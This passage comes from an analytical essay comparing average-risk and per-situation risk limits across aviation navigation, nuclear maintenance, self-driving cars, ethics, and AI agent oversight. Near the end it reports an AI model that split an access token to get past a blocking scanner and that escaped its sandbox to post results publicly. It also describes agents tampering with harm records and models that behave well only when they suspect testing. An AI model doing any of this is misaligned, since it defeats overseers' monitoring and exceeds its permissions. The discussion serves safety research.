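Pilots who use satellite navigation to approach a runway need to know how far the indicated position could be from the true one. Pullen and Joerger explain in *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* that engineers call the trust a user can place in such a system its integrity. The FAA's Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) broadcasts corrections to GPS signals, along with data from which each aircraft calculates a protection level, a distance that the position error should have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding. If the protection level is larger than the approach allows, the pilot is not permitted to use that approach.

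Walter, Enge and DeCleene write in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* that the one-in-ten-million limit applies in principle to every approach, not to the average over all conditions. The difference matters when the upper atmosphere disturbs the signals. Suppose one approach in 10,000 takes place during a severe disturbance, when the error has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the protection level, and the other approaches carry no risk. The average risk is then one in a hundred million, a tenth of the limit, but an aircraft that approaches during the disturbance faces a thousand times the permitted risk.

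Pullen, Walter and Enge argued in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* (2011) that this standard is too strict for cars, trains and ships. They found no single definition of specific risk in aviation, so they defined it as the probability of unsafe conditions, assuming that every credible unknown event that could be known occurs. Engineers who follow this approach take each plausible type of fault and assume that it has happened with the characteristics that would harm the user most, however unlikely that combination is.

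The main example is a ground-based system for landing aircraft. An extreme disturbance in the upper atmosphere could cause a 40-metre error, but the circumstances required almost certainly have a combined probability below 10⁻¹⁰ per approach. The ground station still has to guard against this error, so it broadcasts exaggerated error estimates that make the approach unavailable whenever the satellites' positions could allow a worst-case error above 28 metres. Pilots therefore lose the service at many times when it would almost certainly have been accurate.

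Pullen and colleagues think that this can harm safety as well as convenience. Engineers who concentrate on a few extreme cases have less time for others, such as several receivers failing together because of a shared design fault. The method also builds aviation's aversion to risk into the probabilities, so a harbour pilot or a railway cannot separate the estimated danger from someone else's judgement of how much danger is acceptable. With an average, each user could apply their own judgement afterwards and compare the benefit of an extra sensor directly with its cost.

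Researchers used WAAS's performance from 2004 to 2010 to estimate how cautious it was. The records held about 4.25 billion measurements, equivalent to perhaps 28 to 140 million independent ones. If the protection levels had been exact one-in-ten-million bounds for the average user, about 3 to 14 errors should have exceeded them. Instead, the protection level at the time of each quarter's largest error was, on average, more than five times that error.

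They concluded that users who accept average risk could divide the horizontal protection level by about 2.5. A typical value of 15 to 20 metres would then fall to about 6 to 8 metres. This could determine whether a boat can rely on the system to enter a narrow marina. In one calculation, the satellites could support a given limit more than 99.9% of the time, up from about 98.5%.

The records are better evidence about ordinary conditions than about the rare disturbances the strict limit is meant to guard against. Pullen and colleagues warn that neither theory nor data can reliably predict errors at a probability of one in ten million, and they call their reductions preliminary until someone carries out a full risk assessment. With the smaller bound, a captain entering the marina during a severe disturbance would see 7 metres and a stated risk of one in ten million, but that risk would be an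 average across voyages, and the risk at that moment could be far higher.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear plant operators put their plants in riskier conditions on purpose. They have to take backup pumps and generators out of service to maintain them, and while one is out of service, the plant has less protection against an accident.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures a plant's average risk by its core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the reactor core. The NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000 per year. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies this measure to permanent changes at a plant. An increase of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. The NRC will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 per year if the plant's total stays below the benchmark.

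NUMARC 93-01, the industry's guidance for complying with the NRC's maintenance rule, sets two further limits on temporary maintenance. The first applies to the total risk added by each configuration, meaning each set of equipment out of service. Operators multiply the increase in core damage frequency by the time the configuration will last. If the result is above one in a million, they should take steps to manage the risk, and if it is above one in 100,000, they should not normally enter the configuration voluntarily. The second applies to the risk at any moment. Operators should think carefully before voluntarily entering a configuration with a core damage frequency above one in 1,000 per year, even briefly.

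Suppose a plant normally has a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Maintenance that raises it to 5 × 10⁻⁴ for a week adds about 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, just within the larger budget. Another job raises the frequency to 5 × 10⁻³ for only an hour, which adds about 6 × 10⁻⁷. That job would be routine under the budget alone, but it exceeds the momentary limit. Later industry guidance, NEI 06-09, replaced the warning with a prohibition on voluntarily exceeding that limit. The NRC accepted this guidance in 2007 for plants that set their repair deadlines by calculated risk.

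The limit is workable because it applies only to configurations that operators enter voluntarily. If a pump breaks down while a generator is already out for maintenance, the plant may exceed one in 1,000 per year through no choice of its operators, who must then reduce the risk. But this also makes the rule weaker than a risk ceiling. Operators may start maintenance in an acceptable configuration even though a later breakdown could push the plant over the limit, just as Route 2 can still lead to the bridge.

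### Self-driving cars

The simplest standard for a self-driving car is that it should cause less harm than human drivers. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry adopted a version of this standard, concluding that licensing automated driving is justified only if it promises to reduce harm overall.

Other rules govern how the car behaves in particular situations. United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, forbids the system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To define which collisions are preventable, it includes a model of how quickly a competent and careful human driver would notice another car cutting in and brake. Unlike a fixed risk ceiling, this rule allows the car to be in great danger if a careful driver could not have avoided the collision either.

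Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The first aim could apply to average safety across all driving or to the safety of each manoeuvre.

The two standards can conflict when a car is very good at most things and bad at one. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes over some distance, two of them involving road workers, and automated cars cause 40 over the same distance, ten of them involving road workers. Replacing the human drivers would reduce serious crashes by 60 but make the roads five times as dangerous for road workers, who get little of the benefit.

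A similar problem, though without injuries, led Waymo to announce a software recall in December 2025. The company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, acted after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. It pointed out that its cars had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. The cars could be safer on average and still behave wrongly around school buses, and regulators who looked only at the average would have had no reason to ask for a correction.

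The best argument for judging automated cars by their average risk is that human drivers would go on killing people while the cars were delayed. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND, compared policies that would allow automated cars at different levels of safety. In most of its scenarios, allowing cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives over time than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Requiring the cars to be competent in every situation would often mean waiting.

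Competence in each situation is also much harder to prove from experience than average safety. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than American drivers, whose rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If some type of situation accounts for one death in a hundred, the same proof for that situation alone would take about 27.5 billion miles. Regulators therefore have to rely on simulations and staged tests, which cover only the situations someone has thought of.

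### What the added limits buy and what they cost

If an engineer's estimates are right, limits on specific situations may prevent very few accidents. In EASA's example, inspecting for failure A every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would have about 0.02 fewer accidents, and mechanics would carry out four times as many inspections for failure A.

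The limits matter more if the estimates are wrong, and EASA accepts that data on component failures are often imprecise. If failure A were ten times as common as the manufacturer believed, the pair would cause a catastrophe at a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with inspections every 1,000 hours, which is four times the target. Inspections every 250 hours would keep the rate at about 10⁻⁹, which still meets the target. The limit on the second failure protects against even larger mistakes, because the risk would be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour even if every aircraft in the fleet had the latent failure. If only the average risk were limited, a manufacturer that believed a latent failure was extremely rare could leave an aircraft with almost no protection once that failure occurred.

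The downsides of this protection depend largely on what happens when a limit forbids something. An airline can keep an aircraft on the ground until mechanics have inspected it, and a nuclear plant can often postpone or reorder maintenance, so the main downsides are expense and delay. A pilot who loses a satellite approach may have to fly to another airport, which carries some risk of its own. Keeping a self-driving car off the road can have far greater downsides, because the people who would have used it mostly travel with human drivers instead.

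## Arguments for each criterion

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants can apply both an average limit and a limit for each situation, because designers can usually meet the two together. An overseer comparing Routes 1 and 2 has to choose between these kinds of limit, because a 10% ceiling excludes the route with the lower total harm probability.

### The case for minimizing the total

The simplest argument for using only the total probability of harm starts from the premise that only harm matters. An agent that crosses the weak bridge safely has hurt nobody, so its time in a high-risk state doesn't count as a loss. The total also already includes every later risk, weighted by the chance of facing it. For example, a 10% chance of facing a 50% risk causes harm as often as an immediate 5% risk. Route 2 is therefore safer than Route 1, and an overseer who forbids Route 2 causes about 46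 more cases of harm per thousand runs.

If an agent only minimizes total harm probability, a ceiling on state risk either leaves the safest policy available and changes nothing, or excludes that policy and adds harm. If the agent also seeks reward, a ceiling can reduce harm, for example by making the agent shut down after a fault. But suppose the best policy under the ceiling has a total harm probability of 3%. A 3% cap on the total would allow that policy and others that the ceiling excludes, so the best policy under the cap earns at least as much reward while keeping the total at or below 3%. By this reasoning, an overseer who wants less harm should lower the cap instead of adding a ceiling.

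Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, makes a similar case against precautionary rules in US government policy. A regulator who always avoided the worst possible outcome would have to reject a drug that would probably save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious long-term problem. Some supporters of precaution would apply it only to outcomes that are plausible enough. But officials need probabilities to set that threshold, and Phillips-Robins argues that they might as well use them to compare costs and benefits directly. Likewise, an overseer who can enforce a ceiling on conditional risk already has an estimate of the total harm probability, because it equals the conditional risk at the start.

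The weakest premise is that the total already includes every later risk. This is true if the total comes from an accurate model and reflects what the agent will actually do. But an overseer has only an estimate, which may come from a faulty model or assume a plan that the agent later abandons. The premise that harm is all that matters is also disputable, because it ignores how a policy divides risk among people.

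### Errors in the model

One argument for a ceiling is that risk estimates are least reliable in dangerous situations, because agents seldom enter them and designers have little data about them. The policy with the lowest estimated total may therefore not be the safest. If the bridge on Route 2 is certain to collapse, the route's total is 10%, slightly worse than Route 1's 9.6%. Like the aircraft rule's limit on second failures, a ceiling also protects against underestimating how often a dangerous state arises. It excludes Route 2 whether the chance of having to cross the bridge is 10% or 40%. At 40%, the route's total would be 20% even if the bridge collapsed only half the time.

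However, the largest errors may not be in the most dangerous states. An estimate of 50% can be too low by a factor of two at most, while an estimate of 1% can be too low by a factor of 100. Doubling the risk of each step on Route 1, as the nested risk measure did, raises its total to 18.3%, which is much higher than Route 2's total even if the bridge always collapses.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why small estimates are so fragile. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

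P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, then the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10%.

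Flaws of this kind are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that the safety analysis for Route 1 is wrong and the true risk is 20% at every step, the total risk is 0.9 × 9.6% + 0.1 × 89.3%, or about 17.5%. A ceiling that favours many small risks over one large one therefore depends heavily on the estimates that are easiest to get badly wrong.

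A ceiling also doesn't help when the model omits a danger. If the designer doesn't know about the bridge, the conditional risk appears to be zero throughout Route 2, so any ceiling allows that route.

### Agents that abandon their plans

The total describes a complete plan, so it is accurate only if the agent follows that plan. Suppose the agent can turn back at the bridge and take Route 1 instead. The overseer approves Route 2 with this fallback because the total harm probability is just under 1%. At the bridge, the agent finds that crossing would be quicker and crosses. If it always does this, the true total is 5%. An overseer who checks the risk again at the bridge against a 10% ceiling would forbid the crossing and send the agent back to Route 1, where the risk is 9.6%.

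This argument assumes that the agent has a reason to abandon its plan. An agent that purely minimizes total harm has no reason to, because its plan is time-consistent. The danger is greater with an agent that seeks reward under a cap, or one whose real objective differs from the overseer's description of it. The plan might also be abandoned if someone retrains or replaces the agent partway through the task.

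Even then, most of the benefit comes from checking the agent again, not from the ceiling. The agent would also go back if, instead of applying a ceiling at the bridge, the overseer required it to choose the continuation with the lowest remaining risk. Neither kind of second check helps on the original Route 2, where the agent can't turn back. To prevent the danger there, the overseer has to predict at the start what the agent will do later, and a ceiling depends on that prediction as much as the total harm probability does.

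### Losing or using the chance to intervene

Overseers cannot foresee every mistake, so safety depends partly on their being able to stop the agent. If the high-risk states are the ones where they can no longer stop it, that is a good reason to keep the agent out of them, even when the estimated risk is modest. Suppose that overseers lose contact with the agent at the bridge, and that it is certain to cause harm without their help. The total probability of harm for Route 2 is then 10%.

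*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls requirements of this type "modal tasks". Its example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. Whether the agent has followed it depends on what the agent could have done at each point, as well as what it did. An agent that crosses a bridge it cannot recross has broken the instruction, even if it never needs to return.

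But overseers may be more likely to notice a high-risk state than an ordinary one. If an agent reaches a visibly weak bridge, they may have time to send help. Suppose they prevent harm at 90% of the bridges the agent reaches. The total for Route 2 falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 50%, or 0.5%. The total for Route 1 stays at 9.6%, because no warning tells overseers which step to stop.

In the earlier division of the total into p × m + d, intervention at a rate k reduces only the first part:

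R = p × m × (1 − k) + d.

The table shows how much the result depends on what happens at the bridge.

| Assumption | Calculation | Total for Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 10% × 50% | 5% |
| Overseers prevent harm at 90% of bridges | 10% × 10% × 50% | 0.5% |
| Overseers attempt a rescue at 90%, but a fifth of rescues cause harm | 10% × (90% × 20% + 10% × 50%) | 2.3% |
| Overseers prevent harm at 90%, but the agent relies on them and goes to a bridge in every run | 100% × 10% × 50% | 5% |
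| Overseers lose contact and harm is certain | 10% × 100% | 10% |

Route 2 is safer than Route 1 in every case except the last. Yet a 10% ceiling on risk rules out Route 2 when overseers prevent harm at 90% of bridges, because in one run in a hundred they miss a bridge and the agent faces a 50% risk. Taking Route 1 to avoid these runs makes harm about 19 times as likely.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models AI agents in finance. When an agent stops behaving as intended, its risk drifts gradually, and a statistical filter can track the drift from what monitors observe. The only sudden jump in the model is a catastrophe, which is irreversible. If overseers can act on the gradual drift, they have a chance to stop the agent before the catastrophe. A policy that replaces slow drift with sudden jumps removes that chance, even if its conditional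 risk never looks high.

The oversight argument therefore supports keeping an agent out of states where overseers cannot see what is happening or cannot act in time. These are not always the states with the highest conditional risk. A ceiling on conditional risk can make oversight harder, because it gives the agent a reason to avoid information that would reveal a danger.

### Fairness to people who face high risk

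Another argument for a ceiling is that imposing a risk can be objectionable even when no harm results. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) discusses a man who plays Russian roulette on someone else. If the gun doesn't fire, the victim can't complain of an injury, but can still object to having been put at serious risk.

The argument belongs to contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's ethical theory, which holds that an act is right only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, and many people's small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one person's large one. They disagree about whether to assess complaints ex ante, using each person's prospects before anyone knows who will lose, or ex post, using what eventually happens to each person.

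A policy can be in everyone's interest beforehand and still treat somebody terribly later. Suikkanen describes a rule under which the authorities pick a few people at random and force them into painful and dangerous medical experiments. Most people would benefit from the research and have little chance of being chosen. The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, avoids this result with a "decomposition test", which requires every stage of a procedure to be justifiable to each person when it is carried out. Forcing an unwilling person into an experiment fails the test, even if the draw was fair. A nested constraint similarly applies the limit again at every point.

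However, Frick's view concerns the risk to each person, not the probability that anyone at all comes to harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, examines his example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives every child an independent 99.9% chance of full protection and otherwise fails.
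- The third fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 whom doctors have already identified.

The second and third vaccines both lead to about 1,000 deaths, so the number of deaths alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Frick prefers the second to the first because each child's risk of death under the second is only 0.1%. He prefers the first to the third because 1,000 children are certain to die under the third. A ceiling on the probability that at least one child dies would forbid both the second and the third, since at least one death is almost certain under each. The fairness argument therefore supports a separate ceiling on each person's risk.

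It also matters whether the ceiling depends on what people know. Rüger imagines that doctors have identified 1,000 children for whom the third vaccine will fail, but a computer fault has made it impossible to tell which children. Each child's estimated risk is then 0.1%, so Frick's view would permit the vaccine. Rüger finds this implausible, because 1,000 children will suffer the same kind of harm whether or not the records are available.

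Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, responds by using objective risk. In one of the paper's cases, a dust cloud over California will kill the one person among 40 million who has an unknown genetic condition. That person's objective risk is 100%, even though nobody knows who it is. If a truly random device has yet to select the victim, each person's objective risk is one in 40 million. On this view, anyone endangered by the machine with the hidden defect has a complaint about a 50% risk even before a test finds the defect. The view therefore supports calculating a ceiling from the facts rather than the agent's information.

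In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that two acts can differ morally even if they are equally likely to kill someone. In one example, someone must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The probability of a death is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box. The person facing the revolver certainly exists and can demand a justification, while there may be nobody in the box to whom one could give a reason for sparing it.

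The most doubtful premise in the fairness argument is that complaints never add up. In another of Frick's cases, a mine owner can spend money either on rescuing a trapped miner, Jones, or on cutting 100 future workers' risk of death from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because each worker's risk would fall by only two percentage points. With 1,000 workers, the safety work would save about 20 lives, and Frick concedes that rescuing Jones would then go too far. Rüger reports that Frick proposes adding a separate principle that takes overall loss of life into account. A fixed ceiling on each person's risk does not allow for this principle, however many lives are at stake.

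A rule based only on present chances can also undo a fair decision. Suppose a doctor has one dose for two patients and tosses a coin. After the toss, one patient is certain to get the dose and the other has no chance of it, so a rule that required equal chances at every moment would require another toss. *Assessing risky social situations* describes this objection to valuing equal chances, along with a reply by Epstein and Segal. If the rule also takes past chances into account, the first toss has already treated the patients equally, so no second toss is needed. This reply does not work for a ceiling that applies afresh at every point, because such a ceiling disregards the fair chance that the losing patient had.

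Concern for whoever ends up worst off does not always lead to a ceiling either. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine a benefactor choosing between two medicines for two children. The first leaves each child with a well-being of 0.8. The second leaves one child, chosen at random, with 1 and the other with 0.65, so each child's expected well-being is 0.825. If the benefactor cares enough about the worse-off child, she would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would get 0.65, whichever child it was. She should therefore choose it without knowing, even though the second gives both children better prospects.

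This principle does not settle the choice between Routes 1 and 2. An overseer who knew only that the agent would have to cross the bridge would consider Route 1 safer, while one who knew there would be no crossing would consider Route 2 safer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument has no force when the best choice depends on the missing information, or when only one person's interests are at stake. If the same willing person bears all the risk on either route, fairness gives little reason to prefer the route with the higher total probability of harm.

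### Putting every concern into the model

Supporters of minimizing total harm probability can reply that all these concerns belong in the calculation. An overseer who doubts the model can average over several models, predict how the agent will actually behave, and include the chance that someone intervenes. The agent can then minimize the corrected total without a separate limit on how risky a state it may enter.

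This often works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the bridge is certain to collapse, and otherwise the risk is 50%. The conditional risk at the bridge is then 60%, and Route 2's total risk is 6%, still below Route 1's. Route 1 becomes safer only if the overseer is more than about 91% sure that the bridge will always collapse, so the mere possibility of this is not a reason to forbid Route 2.

The overseer can also count the loss of control as a harm. If reaching the bridge counts as fully harmful because nobody can stop the agent there, Route 2 has a total harm probability of 10% and the agent takes Route 1. Unlike a ceiling, this method allows a trade-off. If the chance of reaching the bridge were 9%, the agent would still take Route 2.

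The accuracy of the calculation depends on which possibilities the model includes. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risks from advanced AI, discusses a standard insurance model that combines the rate of accidents with the size of each loss. Analysts must describe possible accidents before they can use the model. The paper quotes a warning that nobody can fully anticipate how an AI system will behave once people find new uses for it or it meets other agents. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that no argument can fully account for its own flaws. A second, independent argument can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

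People can assign the wrong probabilities even to a known danger. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in American share prices between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a largest rise of about 16%. Phillips-Robins rejects precautionary rules but, for this reason, wants officials to support their calculations with a separate argument in words. A ceiling could similarly check a calculation that makes an extremely dangerous state look too rare to matter.

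A mathematical result also limits which concerns an agent's reward can express. Skalse and Abate study rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which the agent adds up over time with later rewards discounted. Minimizing the probability of an irreversible harm fits this form, apart from the discounting. But Skalse and Abate prove that such a reward generally cannot rank all policies the way a cap does.

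Suppose option A earns 10 units with a 15% risk of harm, option B earns nothing with a 5% risk, and the cap is 10%. A coin flip between them earns 5 units on average with a 10% risk. Under the cap, the coin flip is better than A, which is too risky, and better than B, which earns less. But the expected reward of a coin flip is always the average of the two options' expected rewards, so it can't be higher than both.

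The same problem arises for contractualists who want to minimize the highest risk to any one person. If a 10% risk could fall on either of two people, flipping a coin to decide who faces it gives each a 5% risk before the flip. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. In such a sum, many people's small risks can outweigh one person's large risk, which contractualists reject.

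The theorem is less restrictive if the designer already knows the best policy and only needs a reward that makes it optimal. Such a reward exists for any policy that doesn't randomize and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate consider this of limited use because training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Their proof keeps the states and actions fixed, so it doesn't rule out planners that record extra information, such as the remaining risk allowance.

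Designers may also describe the harm itself incorrectly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that human preferences are too complex to write down in full. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe once it is capable enough, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. A ceiling based on the same faulty description of harm would miss the same catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capabilities, which they show can produce valuable results as well as prevent disaster.

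## What overseers of AI agents can require

A cap on total harm probability and a ceiling on conditional risk both require someone to estimate a probability. Aircraft engineers can start from the failure rates of known parts, but nobody has a full list of the states an AI agent might reach as it browses the web, writes code and works on other people's computers, let alone the chance of harm in each. Overseers considering either limit therefore have to ask who would measure the risk and what would happen when an agent exceeded the limit.

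### A guardrail that checks each action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues propose that a separate program estimate the risk of each action just before the agent takes it, and reject the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The program doesn't know how the world works. It starts with many theories, each of which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and for harm, and with a prior probability for each theory. As observations D arrive, a theory τ gains weight if it predicted them well:

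P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

The paper compares the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can be wrong if the correct expert is in the minority. An overseer who always followed the most pessimistic expert would never underestimate the risk, but the data may have almost ruled out that expert's theory. The guardrail therefore searches for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

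The simpler version picks the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the true theory has a prior above zero, the theorem guarantees that the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, but it doesn't specify how much data this takes. Any other theory with a larger product must then predict more harm than the true one, so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

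Another version of the guardrail does not assume that an agent's observations are independent draws, since the agent's actions affect what it sees next. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. The proof uses the same kind of inequality as the bound on reaching a high-risk state. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises on average, so the chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk at any step. For a true theory with a prior of 1% and a confidence of 95%, α has to be below 0.05%.

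Suppose there are four theories and α is 5%.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of the action | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 30% | 1% | Yes |
| C | 9% | 20% | Yes |
| D | 1% | 90% | No |

The average predicted risk is 3.1%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action under a 10% threshold. Both cautious versions use theory C's estimate of 20% and reject the action. With α at 0.5%, the guardrail would also keep theory D, which would raise the guardrail's estimate to 90%.

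Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions. The agent learns from experience which actions give high rewards, but any single reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the run, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The guardrail rejected few actions when α was close to one, and many runs ended in an explosion. When α was close to zero, it rejected almost every action and the agent got little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Its theoretical guarantee therefore brought no clear practical advantage in this game, where the program could calculate every probability exactly.

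Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed explosions in many runs when its threshold was 10% per action. A run can last 25 actions, and at a 10% risk each, the chance of an explosion is 93%. With any per-action cap, the total risk depends on the length of the run. To keep the total risk at 10% in this game, the threshold would have to be about 0.42%.

A guardrail that looks only one step ahead has another problem on Route 2. It lets the agent walk up to the weak bridge, because that step harms nobody, and then rejects every way across. In the game, the run ends when the guardrail rejects every action, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may have no safe way to stop. The overseer could instead define harm to include anything that goes wrong later in the run. The threshold would then work as a ceiling on conditional risk, but the guardrail would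 also have to predict the agent's later behavior.

For realistic theories, the calculation is far too large to do exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate it, and warn that the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The agent might also tamper with the records of harm. Until it does, the theory that predicts harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. Afterwards, the wrong theory fits better. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the agent first tries to tamper, and can reject that attempt if tampering is a harm under the true theory.

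### Training against catastrophes and getting out of danger

A developer can also try to minimize the total probability of harm directly during training. This assumes a judge that can recognize a catastrophe in the record of any run, real or invented. An adversary invents situations meant to make the agent fail, and the developer trains the agent on each failure with a very low reward. The agent starts real work only once the adversary can no longer make it fail. The developer then scores it by the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe, and by its reward if it doesn't. Because the failures are invented, the agent can learn from catastrophes without causing any, unlike an agent that trains a safety critic only on its own experience.

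This approach assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. This assumption is plausible only if the judge blames the agent for bad decisions, not bad luck. The developer then limits the probability of a catastrophic mistake, which can be much lower than the probability of a catastrophe. On Route 1, for example, the judge might excuse every case of harm because the agent had no warning. The judge also has to recognize a disastrous plan that looks harmless, which gets harder the more the agent's abilities exceed the judge's.

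The adversary will miss rare failures too. If a model fails on one input in a trillion, a billion test inputs will almost certainly contain no failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore proposes estimating the probability of failure from the network's internal structure. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on one input in a hundred, the estimate is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, assuming the features are independent. Such estimates might also expose a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as tests. It would occasionally misclassify a test as real use, so its probability of catastrophe would be higher than a harmless model's. In the experiments the center describes, however, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, which draws extra samples from the inputs most likely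 to cause failure.

Some tasks start in a high-risk state. An agent asked to stop a spreading computer worm, for example, is in one before it has done anything. Suppose the probability of irreversible damage is 0.1% per hour until someone contains the worm. An agent that needs 20 hours has a total harm probability of about 2%, and one that needs 200 hours has about 18%, so speed matters more here than caution at each step. Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that can consult an adviser can make the probability of catastrophe approach zero, even in problems where the adviser would almost certainly fail alone. The adviser has to recognize a good plan but doesn't have to find one in time.

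A rule against entering high-risk states is no use to an agent meant to respond to emergencies. It could even do harm by keeping the agent away from an emergency that people would take ten times as long to end on their own. In these cases, an overseer should compare the probability of harm, given the emergency, with and without the agent's help.

### Limits on how long an agent acts alone

Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that rules against extinction and other global catastrophes should limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, and should not refer to states. Nobody can define or observe the full state of an open-ended world, but developers know which actions they have made available to an agent, and the agent can keep a record of them. Each action must be acceptable by itself. The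 regulator would allow sequences of T actions once there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, whatever state the agent starts in.

Under this proposal, a developer would submit the list of permitted actions, the maximum length of an action sequence, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. At the limit, the agent would shut down or continue under close human supervision. Regulators could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as commands to other programs, and ignore the text an agent produces while reasoning.

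One developer's experience supports the idea that acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked alone for very long periods. When a scanner stopped it from using an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. Another time, it spent an hour searching for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It found one and posted its results on a public website. Earlier models had given up on posting results.

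A limit of a few minutes might have prevented that escape, but the number of actions is only a rough guide to danger, because a single command can disable a monitor and 10,000 searches of a library catalogue may harm nobody. The evidence is also hard to gather. To show with 95% confidence that sequences of a given length cause harm less than once in a million runs, a developer needs about three million runs without any harm, and must then start again for the next length.

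The limit also resets after every human check, like a risk budget that is renewed each time an agent replans, so it limits total risk only if the check removes whatever risk has built up. Osogami also has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance, and accepts that the rule will slow the growth of autonomy, as it is meant to.

OpenAI paused its model and then added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, can pause the session and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. This is closer to a limit on conditional risk, since the monitor judges what the agent's history is leading to. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and staff judged all the misses minor. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on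 its machine, but it timed out and did nothing. An overseer who counts harms would record none in this case, but might rate it as serious if judging by how likely harm was just beforehand.

### What developers' rules limit now

Most safety rules at the leading developers are conditions for entering a new stage. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the "Critical" level, the same standard applies during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

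These thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how likely it is to do it. A model that almost never misuses its skill faces the same threshold as one that often does, and the difference matters only when someone judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

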